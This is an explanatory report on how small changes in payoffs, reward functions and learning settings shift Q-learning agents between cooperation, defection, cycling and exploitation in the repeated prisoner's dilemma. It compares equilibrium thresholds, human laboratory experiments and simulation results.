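# How small changes in rewards tip learning agents between cooperation and exploitation in repeated games

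## What are the agents, the games and the rewards?

In a repeated game, the same agents face the same choice each round, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do as well. Programs that learn such a game by trial and error can settle into cooperation, mutual harm, or an arrangement where one keeps giving way and the other benefits, and a modest change in the payoffs can decide which. In *Algorithmic Cooperation*, Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026) paired simple learning programs in a two-player game that gave each player 40 points a round when both cooperated. After training, the programs cooperated about 3% of the time. In an otherwise identical game that gave 48 points, they cooperated 84% of the time. Human players facing the same two sets of payoffs went only from 80% to 89%, so the programs' switch depends on how they learn as well as on the payoffs.

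### A single round

The game is the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the payoff to the player choosing the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 32, 40 or 48 | S = 12 |
| **Defect** | T = 50 | P = 25 |

T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment when both defect, and S the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. The values here come from Kasberger and colleagues, and this report uses them as its running example, varying R.

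In a single round, defecting earns a higher reward whatever the other player does. It earns 50 instead of R if the other player cooperates, and 25 instead of 12 if the other player defects. But both players get more from mutual cooperation (R each) than from mutual defection (25 each). R also has to exceed 31, the average of 50 and 12, or the players could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other. R = 32 is only 1 above that threshold.

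Whether the step from 40 to 48 counts as small depends on the measure. It raises the reward by a fifth, but it cuts the extra profit from defecting on a cooperator by four fifths, from 10 points to 2.

### Many rounds

Repetition matters because a defection today can reduce an agent's payoffs tomorrow. The discount factor, δ, is the weight that an agent gives to the next round relative to this one. A payoff two rounds away is weighted by δ², and so on, so a payoff of x every round for ever is worth x/(1−δ). At δ = 0.9, 40 points a round is worth 400 and 25 a round is worth 250. Experimenters often implement δ as the chance that another round follows. Kasberger and colleagues told some of their human players to imagine a twenty-sided die that ends the game when it lands on 20, which gives δ = 0.95 and an average game of twenty rounds. The next section uses game theory to work out how large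 δ must be for cooperation to hold at given payoffs.

An agent can punish a partner for defecting only if it remembers the defection. A memory-one agent bases its action only on what both players did in the last round. There are four possible situations, written with the agent's own move first: CC, CD, DC and DD. With two possible actions in each, there are 16 strategies. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that only three of these strategies form an equilibrium when both players use them, meaning that neither player would gain by switching alone.

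| Last round | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | D | D | C |

Grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift differ only in what they do after both players defect (DD). Grim trigger defects again while win-stay lose-shift cooperates, and this difference determines how a pair recovers from a mistake. Suppose two grim-trigger players have been cooperating and one defects once by mistake. In that round (DC), the defector gets 50 and the other gets 12. Both players remember the defection, so both defect in the next round. They then remember DD and keep defecting for ever.

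Two win-stay lose-shift players start the same way, with one round of DC and then one of DD. But after DD both cooperate, so they are back at CC in the third round. The player who slipped has earned 50 and then 25, instead of R twice. If one of two players who always defect cooperates by accident, it earns 12 points in that round, and then both go back to earning 25.

A partner that always defects can exploit this forgiveness. Win-stay lose-shift cooperates after every round of mutual defection (DD), so against this partner it alternates between cooperating and defecting. It averages 18.5 points a round, while its partner averages 37.5.

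### How the agents learn

Nobody hands these strategies to the programs. Most of the research uses Q-learning, in which the learner keeps a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run value of taking action a in situation s. A memory-one learner in this game has eight such numbers, for four situations and two actions. After each round it corrects one of them:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\text{reward} + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

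Here s′ is the learner's next situation, and the learning rate α sets how strongly the new result moves the old estimate. In an example with R = 40, δ = 0.9 and α = 0.15, both players cooperated last round, and the learner values defecting in that situation at 300. It defects, the partner cooperates, and it earns 50. It is now in DC, where its better action has an estimated value of 260. The bracketed term is 50 + 0.9 × 260 = 284, so the new estimate is 0.85 × 300 + 0.15 × 284 = 297.6. The estimate for defecting falls even though the learner just earned the highest payoff in the game, because defecting led to a situation with a low estimated value.

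Under the ε-greedy rule for choosing actions, the learner takes the action with the higher estimate with probability 1−ε and picks one at random with probability ε, the exploration rate. Without some random moves, it might never find out what the other action is worth.

Those random moves are also accidents of the kind described above. Suppose both players explore in 5% of rounds. Half of the random picks land on the action the player would have taken anyway, so each player departs from its strategy in 2.5% of rounds, and a cooperating pair has an accident about once every twenty rounds. Two grim-trigger players then stay stuck until both happen to cooperate in the same round, which has a 1 in 1,600 chance of happening in any given round. Over a long run, they cooperate with each other in little more than 1% of rounds. Two win-stay lose-shift players with the same accident rate cooperate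 with each other in about 90% of rounds. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, also find that win-stay lose-shift is more robust to exploration than grim trigger.

Grim trigger is also difficult to learn against. In simulations from *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021), a learner's first defection made its grim-trigger partner defect permanently. The learner still learned grim trigger, but several of its estimates did not converge to their true values. Meylahn and Schäfer, whose learners never stop exploring, rarely saw the strategy. But when Kasberger and colleagues randomly rematched their programs within groups of ten, grim trigger became the main way of cooperating, though overall cooperation was much lower.

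Some learners have no memory of past play. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, study a Q-learner that stores only two numbers in this game, one per action. It updates them as before, but its action cannot depend on what its partner just did, so it cannot deliberately retaliate. Always defecting is then the only equilibrium. Banchio and Mantegazza nevertheless find that such learners go through long spells of joint cooperation broken by spells of joint defection. Geng and colleagues trace similar cooperation to too little exploration and show that it vanishes once ε passes a threshold. A later section explains why this cooperation arises.

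### Four ways a pair can end up

Long-run play in this game falls into four broad patterns. The payoffs are for R = 40.

| Outcome | Typical rounds | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | CC, CC, CC … | 40 and 40 |
| Mutual defection | DD, DD, DD … | 25 and 25 |
| One-sided exploitation | DC, DC, DC … | 50 and 12 |
| Cycling | CC, DD, CC, DD … | 32.5 and 32.5 |

When play moves between outcomes, whether it counts as exploitation depends on who gains over the long run. A win-stay lose-shift player facing a permanent defector goes through a repeating cycle and loses out each time, so this is exploitation. Meylahn and Schäfer found that pairs could spend a fair share of their time in CD and DC, but the two players split the roles of "traitor and sucker" about equally, so this is turn-taking rather than exploitation.

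A cooperation rate alone cannot separate these patterns. A rate of 50% could mean that all pairs cycle, that half the pairs always cooperate and half never do, or that every pair consists of a victim and an exploiter. This matters because cycling was common. Kasberger and colleagues found that in their main runs, where exploration fades away, 56% of the programs at R = 48 and δ = 0.9 learned to cooperate only after both players had defected. Two programs using this strategy, which they call win-shift lose-shift, alternate between CC and DD indefinitely. They never saw a human use it.

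### When cooperation is the problem

The players can also be two shops that sell similar goods and each choose a high or a low price. If both charge the high price, each makes a profit of R. If one undercuts the other, it takes most of the customers and makes 50, while its rival makes 12. If both charge the low price, each makes 25. This is the same prisoner's dilemma, with "cooperate" meaning "keep the price high".

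In this game, mutual cooperation is collusion and mutual defection is ordinary price competition. At R = 40, the two shops together make 80 a round from high prices and 50 from low ones. The buyers, who are not players, pay for the shops' cooperation through higher prices. A researcher who wants two delivery robots to share a corridor hopes the learners will cooperate, while a competition authority watching two pricing programs hopes they won't, though the learners may be identical. Kasberger and colleagues caution that a game with two actions may miss much of the strategy in a real market. The simulated pricing markets discussed later allow many more prices.

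### Three things one can change

The opening case changed the game's payoffs, which are what each outcome is worth to an agent. A designer can instead keep the payoffs fixed and change the reward function, the rule that produces the number the learner trains on. Suppose R stays at 40, but each learner's reward is its own payoff plus a fifth of its partner's. Mutual cooperation now yields a reward of 48, just as in the opening case. Defecting on a cooperator yields 52.4, mutual defection 30, and cooperating with a defector 22. The learners therefore train on a dilemma in which defecting gains them less, while their actual payoffs remain 40, 50, 25 and 12.

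Some changes to the reward function don't affect which action the agent prefers. For example, Meylahn and Schäfer multiply every payoff by 1−δ before the update, which keeps the estimates between S and T. In the worked example, that would divide all the values by ten, and the same action would still have the highest value.

The third group is the learning settings: the learning rate α, the exploration rate ε and how it changes over time, the length of memory, and the starting estimates. In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) held the game and the discount factor δ fixed and found that the share of runs ending in cooperation still depended on α and ε. Kasberger and colleagues treat the discount factor as part of the environment, while Meylahn and Schäfer treat it as a setting of the algorithm. For a shop that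 may close next year, it is part of the environment. But in most of these simulations the game never ends at random during training and δ appears only in the update rule, so it makes more sense there to call it a setting.

The opening case also depends on such settings. Its learners explored in at least 5% of rounds throughout training. In the main runs, where exploration faded to zero, the same increase from R = 40 to R = 48 raised cooperation from 39% to 66%. This comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of the 5% floor, because the parameter tables also list a much slower fade for the runs with the floor.

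### Jump or slope

Tipping here means a large change in long-run behaviour caused by a small change in a payoff, reward weight or setting. It can be a true jump, where behaviour just below a critical value differs from behaviour just above it by a fixed amount, however close the two values are. It can also be a steep slope, where behaviour changes fast but continuously, so a small enough step always has a small effect. Someone setting a payoff on a slope can limit unwanted changes in behaviour by setting it more precisely, but near a jump even a tiny error can cause the full change if it crosses the critical value.

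A rise from 3% to 84% over eight points of R doesn't show whether the change is sudden or gradual, because nobody measured the values in between. Meylahn and Schäfer used a finer grid, varying R in steps worth about one point on the scale of the running example. They mapped the contours where a strategy takes up 10%, 50% and 90% of the time that the main strategies account for. The distance between the 10% and 90% contours is the width of the transition.

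Averages can also hide differences between pairs. At R = 40, average cooperation was 39%, but most pairs cooperated either almost always or almost never. The standard deviation across runs was 45 percentage points, close to the 49 that would result if every pair either always cooperated or never did. Average cooperation can therefore rise smoothly with the payoff even when individual pairs settle near one extreme, because the payoff changes only the odds of which extreme they reach.

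A further sign is hysteresis, where behaviour fails to return once the change that caused a switch is undone. The underlying dependence on history can be tested by starting the same learners from very different estimates and checking whether they end up behaving alike. Meylahn and Schäfer ran this test from ten starting points over 200 million rounds, and counted a setting as settled only if the time spent in each main strategy differed by less than five percentage points across all ten. Most settings met this criterion when there was enough exploration and learning was fast enough, but when there was little exploration and learning was slow, a pair's starting point still affected its behaviour at the end.

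## At which payoffs does game theory say cooperation can hold?

Game theory assumes that players know the payoffs and can work out what each strategy would earn against the other player's. Whether two such players can sustain cooperation in equilibrium depends on how much a single defection earns, how much the defector loses afterwards, and how heavily the players weigh the future.

### How patient the players must be

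Suppose two players use grim trigger and have cooperated so far. A player that goes on cooperating earns R every round, which is worth R/(1−δ). A player that defects earns T now, after which its partner defects for ever. The best reply to a permanent defector is to defect as well, for P a round, so defecting is worth T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}$$

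Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives R ≥ (1−δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

At R = 40, a defector gains 10 points at once and loses 15 in every later round. With δ = 0.4, those later losses are worth 15 × 0.4/0.6 = 10 points, the same as the immediate gain.

Win-stay lose-shift punishes for one round only, so a defector earns T, then P, and from the third round on the same as if it had never defected. Only two rounds matter: R + δR for cooperating against T + δP for defecting. Cooperating is at least as good when

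$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{R-P}$$

The same comparison applies after mutual defection, when the strategy again has both players cooperate. After a round in which only one player cooperated, the strategy has both defect. A player that deviated by cooperating would earn S instead of P and delay the return to cooperation. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* derives both thresholds from the long-run value of each action in each of the four situations.

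The milder punishment requires more patience, and at some payoffs no amount is enough. At R = 32, a player gains 18 points by defecting and loses at most 7 in the single round of punishment, so win-stay lose-shift can't hold at any δ below 1. It can hold only if R is above 37.5, the average of T and P.

Neither formula contains S. A player deciding whether to defect on a partner that will cooperate compares T with R now, and P with R later. It would earn S by cooperating while its partner defects, but in both calculations that happens only if the player itself breaks the pattern. S has to be lower than P, so that defecting is the best reply during a punishment, but how much lower makes no difference.

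At δ = 0.75, grim trigger becomes an equilibrium once R reaches 31.25, and win-stay lose-shift once R reaches about 39.3. Raising R from 39 to 40 therefore adds an equilibrium, although the incentives barely change. At 39, defecting against win-stay lose-shift gains 11 points and loses 10.5 in the next round, after discounting. At 40, it gains 10 and loses 11.25. The net gain from defecting passes smoothly through zero, so whether behaviour changes abruptly there depends on how sharply the players respond to an advantage of half a point.

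### The fear of being exploited

Both thresholds assume that each player is sure of the other's strategy. A player that isn't sure has to consider S, its payoff if it cooperates and the other defects.

Suppose a player expects its partner to use grim trigger with probability p and to always defect otherwise, and chooses between the same two strategies. If the partner turns out to use grim trigger, choosing grim trigger rather than always defect gains

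$$A = \frac{\delta (R-P)}{1-\delta} - (T-R)$$

This is the value of all the later rounds of cooperation, less the profit from defecting in the first round. If the partner always defects, choosing grim trigger loses P−S, because the player earns S in the first round and P after that. Grim trigger is the better choice when pA exceeds (1−p)(P−S), and the two are equal at

$$p^* = \frac{P-S}{P-S+A}$$

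When p is below p\*, the player does better by defecting from the start. The range from 0 to p\* is the basin of attraction of always defect, so the basin's size is p\*. If A isn't positive, grim trigger never does better than always defect, and the size is 1.

Cooperation is risk dominant when grim trigger is the best reply to a partner equally likely to use either strategy, which means that p\* is at most one half. That requires A to be at least P−S, or

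$$\delta \ge \frac{T+P-R-S}{T-S}$$

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the same threshold from properties that a sensible criterion should have. One is that cooperation should disappear as S falls without limit. Another is that the profit from exploiting a cooperator, T−R, and the loss from being exploited, P−S, should carry equal weight. Equal weighting is a substantial assumption, since the definition of an equilibrium doesn't require it. *Prisoners’ other Dilemma* also supports the threshold, by comparing a cooperative equilibrium directly with the safe one in which both players always defect.

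The table gives all of these quantities for the running example, with T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12.

| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest δ for grim trigger | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Lowest δ for win-stay lose-shift | none | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Lowest δ for risk dominance | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Basin of always defect, δ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Basin of always defect, δ = 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
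| Basin of always defect, δ = 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

At R = 32 and δ = 0.75, grim trigger is an equilibrium, but a player should choose it only if it is at least 81% confident that its partner will too. Raising R to 40 lowers the required confidence to 27%. At δ = 0.9, the same increase lowers it from 22% to 9%, so a given change in payoff matters less when the players are more patient.

Changing S alone moves the risk-dominance threshold but not the grim-trigger threshold. With R = 40 and δ = 0.75, lowering S from 12 to −10 leaves the grim-trigger threshold at 0.40 but increases the basin of always defect from 0.27 to 0.50. If S falls any further, cooperation is no longer risk dominant.

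### Which threshold people follow

The payoffs in the running example come from a laboratory experiment on people, reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011). In the experiment, 266 New York University undergraduates each played between 23 and 77 repeated games, with a new randomly chosen partner for every game. The chance of another round, δ, was 0.5 or 0.75. Combined with the three values of R, this made six versions of the game, and each participant played only one. The last two columns show the percentage who cooperated in the first round, before they could react to their partner.

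| δ | R | Can cooperation be an equilibrium? | Is it risk dominant? | Basin of always defect | First game | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | No | No | 1 | 34% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40 | Yes | No | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | Yes | Yes | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 32 | Yes | No | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 0.75 | 40 | Yes | Yes | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | Yes | Yes | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |

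Payoffs had only a weak effect on whether people cooperated in their first game, but the effect grew with experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette compared games that began within a participant's first ten rounds with games that began after 110 rounds. Where cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium, its rate fell from 29% to 6%. Where it could be an equilibrium but wasn't risk dominant, the rate also fell, from 31% to 22%. The rate rose only where cooperation was risk dominant, from 47% to 71%.

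Risk dominance was therefore the better guide, but it didn't guarantee cooperation. In three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk dominant, participants cooperated less in the last game than in the first. Behaviour also changed between thresholds. At δ = 0.75, raising R from 40 to 48 crosses no threshold, yet cooperation rose by 24 percentage points. At δ = 0.5, where the same increase makes cooperation risk dominant, cooperation rose by slightly less, 20 points. The size of the basin fits the results more closely. Ranking the six versions by basin size matches their order of cooperation, except that the two with the largest basins below 1 are swapped.

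The pattern also appears in a much larger set of experiments. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016, final version 2018), pooled 15 papers with 2,415 participants and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. By the seventh repeated game, 56% of participants opened with cooperation where it was risk dominant and 16% where it wasn't. By the fifteenth, the figures were 63% and 20%. Nearly three quarters of the participants came from studies co-written by Dal Bó, Fréchette or both, but the main results also held in other researchers' data.

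The survey's estimates also suggest that people's cooperation rises steeply with δ above the risk-dominance threshold, with only a small jump at the threshold itself. In the fifteenth game, cooperation was about 12 percentage points higher just above the threshold than just below it. Each 0.1 increase in δ added about 17 points above the threshold but had no clear effect below it. The estimates pool different experiments, so the jump could partly reflect other differences between them.

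The best evidence that S matters comes from games with a large loss from being exploited. In one version run by Blonski and colleagues, this loss was eight times the gain from exploiting a cooperator. With P = 25 and R = 35, that corresponds to T = 45 and S = −55. Grim trigger can then sustain cooperation in equilibrium if δ is at least 0.5, and the experiment used 0.75. But grim trigger is risk dominant only if δ is at least 0.9, and very few participants cooperated. This version had only 20 participants, but across the survey's whole data set, people also cooperated less when the loss from being exploited was larger.

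*Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013) found an even closer match. In about 37,000 decisions from the later halves of four experiments, the rate of first-round cooperation reached about half almost exactly where δ crossed the risk-dominance threshold. Breitmoser's proposed explanation is that a different kind of equilibrium appears at the same threshold. In this equilibrium, players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, and choose at random if only one of them cooperated. Because players who choose at random sometimes cooperate while the other defects, S directly affects their expected payoffs.

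Dal Bó and Fréchette dispute a later version of this account. In their survey, five simple strategies with no random choices fit 84% of play exactly, counting games of more than one round after participants had gained some experience. Most of that play fits always defect, grim trigger or tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. The threshold is the same whichever account is right. The size of the basin is also the same if tit-for-tat replaces grim trigger, because both strategies play identically against a permanent defector. People rarely used win-stay lose-shift, so these results are little help in judging whether its stricter threshold matters for learners that do use it.

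Chance encounters can also affect whether a group cooperates. In the 2011 experiment at R = 40 and δ = 0.75, participants whose previous partner had opened with cooperation were 34 percentage points more likely to do so themselves. At R = 32 and δ = 0.5, where cooperating is never in a player's interest, the difference was only 7 points. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest in their survey that when people's initial beliefs lie close to the edge of the basin, a few early partners could lead them to very different long-run behaviour. This would help explain why sessions with identical payoffs sometimes diverged.

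Communication can change the relevant threshold. In *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, Andres (2024) let players talk before choosing their strategies and derived a different critical discount factor for this setting. When its predictions differed from those of the two usual critical discount factors, the observed cooperation matched the new predictions.

### Why the thresholds don't settle what learners do

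Always defecting remains an equilibrium however high R is, because cooperating with a partner that always defects lowers a player's payoff by P−S now and gains nothing later. Raising R towards T or δ towards 1 shrinks the basin of attraction of always defecting but doesn't remove it. The thresholds therefore show where cooperation could last between reasoning players, but not whether two players who start with other strategies will reach it.

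The basin calculated above is a range of beliefs about the partner's strategy. Q-learners have no such beliefs, only estimates of what their own actions are worth, so the corresponding basin for them is the set of starting estimates from which the pair ends up defecting. The derivation doesn't imply that the two basins are the same size or that they shrink at the same rate as R rises.

Grim trigger can also be an equilibrium and still yield almost no cooperation. If players slip in 2.5% of rounds, as in the earlier example, the δ it needs at R = 40 rises only from 0.40 to about 0.43, yet the pair hardly ever cooperates. The threshold shows whether a player would want to defect while cooperation lasts, not how long cooperation lasts.

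The predictions can fail in both directions. Learners without memory cooperate for long spells in a game where always defecting is their only equilibrium. In the opening case, from Kasberger and colleagues, δ was 0.9, so both R = 40 and R = 48 satisfy every threshold derived here. Raising R from 40 to 48 shrinks the basin of always defect only from 0.09 to 0.06. These figures give no reason to expect the programs' switch from almost no cooperation to a great deal of it, so an explanation has to include how they learn.

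## Where do learners that remember the last round switch?

In each situation, a Q-learner has an estimate for each of its two actions and usually takes the action with the higher estimate, so it changes strategy when the order of two estimates changes. If it never stops exploring and updating, its estimates keep changing, and a run of unlucky rounds can make the worse action's estimate the higher one. Meylahn and Schäfer's learners therefore don't stay in any equilibrium permanently, and the researchers predict that a pair will spend more time in the equilibrium that is harder to disrupt.

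They prove that no equilibrium traps the learners permanently if the learning rate is small enough. Random moves can produce any finite sequence of play, including one in which a partner seems to follow a strategy it doesn't have. A learner that sees a long enough sequence like this learns the best reply to the apparent strategy. A pair can therefore move from any combination of strategies to any combination of best replies, and it returns to each of these infinitely often. The rest of the premise, that the shares of time settle to the same values from every starting point, is a conjecture. The simulations support it where learning and exploration are fast enough.

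### The smallest gap

For each equilibrium, Meylahn and Schäfer calculate the estimates that fully informed learners would hold. In each of the four situations, they find the gap between the estimates for the better and worse actions. They measure stability by the smallest of the four gaps, because that is where the ranking of the two actions is most likely to reverse. When exploration is very rare, the gaps can be derived in a few lines.

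Suppose both players always defect. Defecting earns P now and in every later round, while cooperating once earns S now and P afterwards. Defecting therefore earns P − S more in all four situations, which is 13 points in the running example.

Now suppose both play win-stay lose-shift. After mutual cooperation or mutual defection, the strategy cooperates, and the gap is the two-round comparison behind its equilibrium threshold:

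$$(R+\delta R)-(T+\delta P)=\delta(R-P)-(T-R)$$

After a round in which only one player cooperated, the gap is larger by (T − R) + (P − S), so those situations are never the weak point. Win-stay lose-shift is the more stable equilibrium when its smallest gap exceeds P − S, which means

$$\delta > \frac{T+P-R-S}{R-P}$$

Win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium whenever its gap is positive, but to dominate, its gap must exceed the one that protects always defect. The boundary for dominance has the same numerator as the risk-dominance threshold but a smaller denominator, R − P instead of T − S, so it is always stricter. It also depends on S, because the worse it is to cooperate with a defector, the harder it is for a pair of defectors to change. At R = 48, lowering S from 12 to 4 raises the boundary from 0.65 to 1.

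Grim trigger drops out of the comparison because a pair that keeps exploring spends nearly all its time in mutual defection under that strategy.

When exploration is more than negligible, the partner's random moves change all the estimates, and the full boundary is

$$\delta^c=\frac{2(T+P-R-S)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,[\,2(R-P)+\varepsilon(P+S-R-T)\,]}$$

The table applies both versions to the running example. The gaps are in points and assume very rare exploration.

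| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap, always defect | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Smallest gap, win-stay lose-shift, δ = 0.75 | not an equilibrium | 1.25 | 15.25 |
| Smallest gap, win-stay lose-shift, δ = 0.9 | not an equilibrium | 3.5 | 18.7 |
| Boundary for δ, very small ε | 4.43 | 1.53 | 0.65 |
| Boundary for δ, ε = 0.05 | 5.55 | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Boundary for δ, ε = 0.1 | 7.25 | 2.07 | 0.84 |

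Since δ is always below 1, no amount of patience makes cooperation dominant when the boundary is above 1. This happens at R = 32 and R = 40. Even with very little exploration, R has to exceed 44 before any δ is high enough.

At R = 48 and δ = 0.75, changing the exploration rate ε alone reverses the prediction. With almost no exploration, win-stay lose-shift has a gap of 15.25 points, against 13 for always defect. At ε = 0.1, its gap falls to 10.9, while the gap for always defect falls only to about 12.5. Win-stay lose-shift depends on the difference between what follows cooperation and what follows defection, and random moves reduce that difference. Once ε passes about 0.165, the boundary exceeds 1 even at R = 48.

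The formula may also explain why raising R from 40 to 48 took cooperation from 3% to 84% in the case that opened the report. In that case, δ was 0.9 and exploration never fell below 5%. With ε = 0.05, the gap protecting win-stay lose-shift rises from 1.6 points at R = 40 to 16.1 at R = 48, while the gap protecting always defect stays close to 13. The two gaps are equal at R = 46.2. Always defect is therefore the more stable equilibrium at R = 40 and win-stay lose-shift the more stable one at R = 48, even though the basin of always defect hardly changes between the two payoffs.

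### How well the boundary predicts

The formula is a heuristic. An equilibrium's stability depends on how far the estimates must move to upset it and on how strongly they fluctuate. Meylahn and Schäfer include only the distance, reasoning that the exploration rate is the same in every equilibrium, though they acknowledge that the fluctuations also depend on the payoffs. The formula also omits the learning rate.

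Meylahn and Schäfer tested the predictions on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. The learning and exploration rates ranged from 0.1 to 0.2 and δ from 0.55 to 0.85. They scored the predictions with macro F1, which measures how well a rule sorts cases into two classes, weighting both classes equally. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always predicts the same outcome scores at most 0.5. They summarise their results as 0.85 to 0.95, but the score depends heavily on what counts as cooperation.

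| A setting counts as cooperative if | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| cooperative strategies take up most of the time spent in the five main strategies | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| the pair is in mutual defection less than half the time | about 0.95 |
| the pair is in mutual cooperation at least half the time | 0.6 to 0.7 |

The formula thus predicts where mutual defection stops dominating much better than where mutual cooperation starts to dominate. One reason is that the first definition counts win-shift lose-shift as cooperative, although a pair using it defects every other round. Another is that exploration keeps interrupting cooperation. At ε = 0.2, two players that never abandon win-stay lose-shift both cooperate only about two thirds of the time, so a moderate amount of play with other strategies brings that share below half. Pairs also spent the most time in one-sided rounds near the boundary and on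 its cooperative side.

Shifting the boundary in either direction along R, P or δ lowered the score, so the formula puts the switch in about the right place. It is less accurate about the boundary's shape. For a given δ and ε, the predicted boundary is a straight line across the possible values of R and P, but the observed one is curved and departs further from the line as δ rises. At high δ, 200 million rounds may also be too few for the starting point to stop mattering. For the same reason, the formula did worse at low exploration and learning rates, with the score falling to 0.85 when both were 0.05 and to 0.82 when both were 0.025.

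Meylahn and Schäfer give no number for the width of the transition. Their argument implies a slope rather than a sudden jump, since a larger gap makes a reversal rarer without ruling it out. The slope can still be steep, because at δ = 0.9 and very low exploration, each extra point of R adds 1.9 points to the gap for win-stay lose-shift and nothing to the gap for always defect.

### A frontier from evolutionary dynamics

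Schaefer (2023) says more about the steepness of the switch in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, and predicts the switch in a different way. He uses a model from evolutionary game theory in which each member of a large population plays either grim trigger or always defect, and the strategy that earns more spreads. The population moves towards cooperation if the share of grim-trigger players is above p\*, the size of the basin of always defect, and towards defection if the share is below it.

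Schaefer treats this as a landscape with a hilltop at p\* and a valley on each side. The depth of each valley measures how strongly the population is pulled towards that outcome. Working through his formula, the depth on the cooperative side divided by the depth on the defecting side comes to

$$1+\frac{1-2p^*}{(p^*)^3(2-p^*)}$$

This equals 1 when the basins are the same size. In his simulations, cooperative strategies started to spread when the ratio reached

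$$\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,K(\alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

where K(α) is a constant that he fitted to the results for each learning rate. At a given learning rate, doubling the exploration rate therefore doubles the ratio that cooperation needs.

At R = 40 and δ = 0.75, p\* is 0.27 and the ratio is about 14. Without the correction K(α)ε, the critical value would be only 3, so cooperation should emerge. But the fitted corrections ranged from about 0.3 to 140, and any correction above 4.8 reverses the prediction. Much of the frontier's accuracy therefore comes from fitting, whereas the formula based on gaps has no fitted constant. Schaefer calls his approach exploratory and doesn't claim to have derived the frontier from the learning rule.

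His simulations covered 150,000 combinations of payoffs and settings, with 100 games of a million rounds for each. Learning and exploration rates ran from 0.01 to 0.1, so they overlap with the range in Meylahn and Schäfer's main test only at 0.1. He also used a different measure, the strategies that the learners held at the end of a game. He counted a pair as cooperative if it would recover from mutual defection and neither player would be exploited more than half the time.

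Cooperation rose gradually at the frontier when the payoffs were near the point where grim trigger stops being an equilibrium. The rise became sharp once the distance from that point exceeded about half its maximum. In the running example at δ = 0.9, R = 40 is at exactly 50% of the maximum distance and R = 48 is at 82%. At δ = 0.75, R = 40 is only at 35%. When Schaefer started the learners with pessimistic estimates, fewer cooperated and the rise was more gradual, but the frontier stayed in the same place.

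Schaefer also compared his learners with people in 24 versions of the game from published experiments. The correlation between their cooperation rates was above 0.8, so payoffs that favour cooperation among people tend to favour it among learners too. However, the rates themselves were often far apart.

### Programs and people in the same twelve games

Kasberger and colleagues combined three values of R with four values of δ and trained 1,000 pairs of programs in each of the twelve games. In the main runs, exploration faded to zero. Once the programs' strategies had stopped changing, the researchers switched off learning and recorded 1,000 more rounds. In another set of runs, exploration never fell below 5% during training. The human figures combine earlier experiments with new sessions, held with 240 participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam, for the four games in which both R and δ were high.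 The table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative.

| δ | R | Programs, exploration fades | Programs, exploration at least 5% | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| 0.50 | 48 | 3 | 0.1 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.35 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 48 | 31 | 16 | 68 |
| 0.90 | 32 | 9 | 0 | 36 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 39 | 3 | 80 |
| 0.90 | 48 | 66 | 84 | 89 |
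| 0.95 | 32 | 38 | 0.4 | 52 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 55 | 74 | 83 |
| 0.95 | 48 | 60 | 92 | 88 |

The boundary based on gaps assumes constant exploration, so it applies only loosely to the main runs, where exploration fades. Once it has faded, a pair keeps its current strategies, including ones that further exploration would have upset. For example, at R = 32 and δ = 0.95, cooperation was 38% with fading exploration and 0.4% with the 5% exploration floor.

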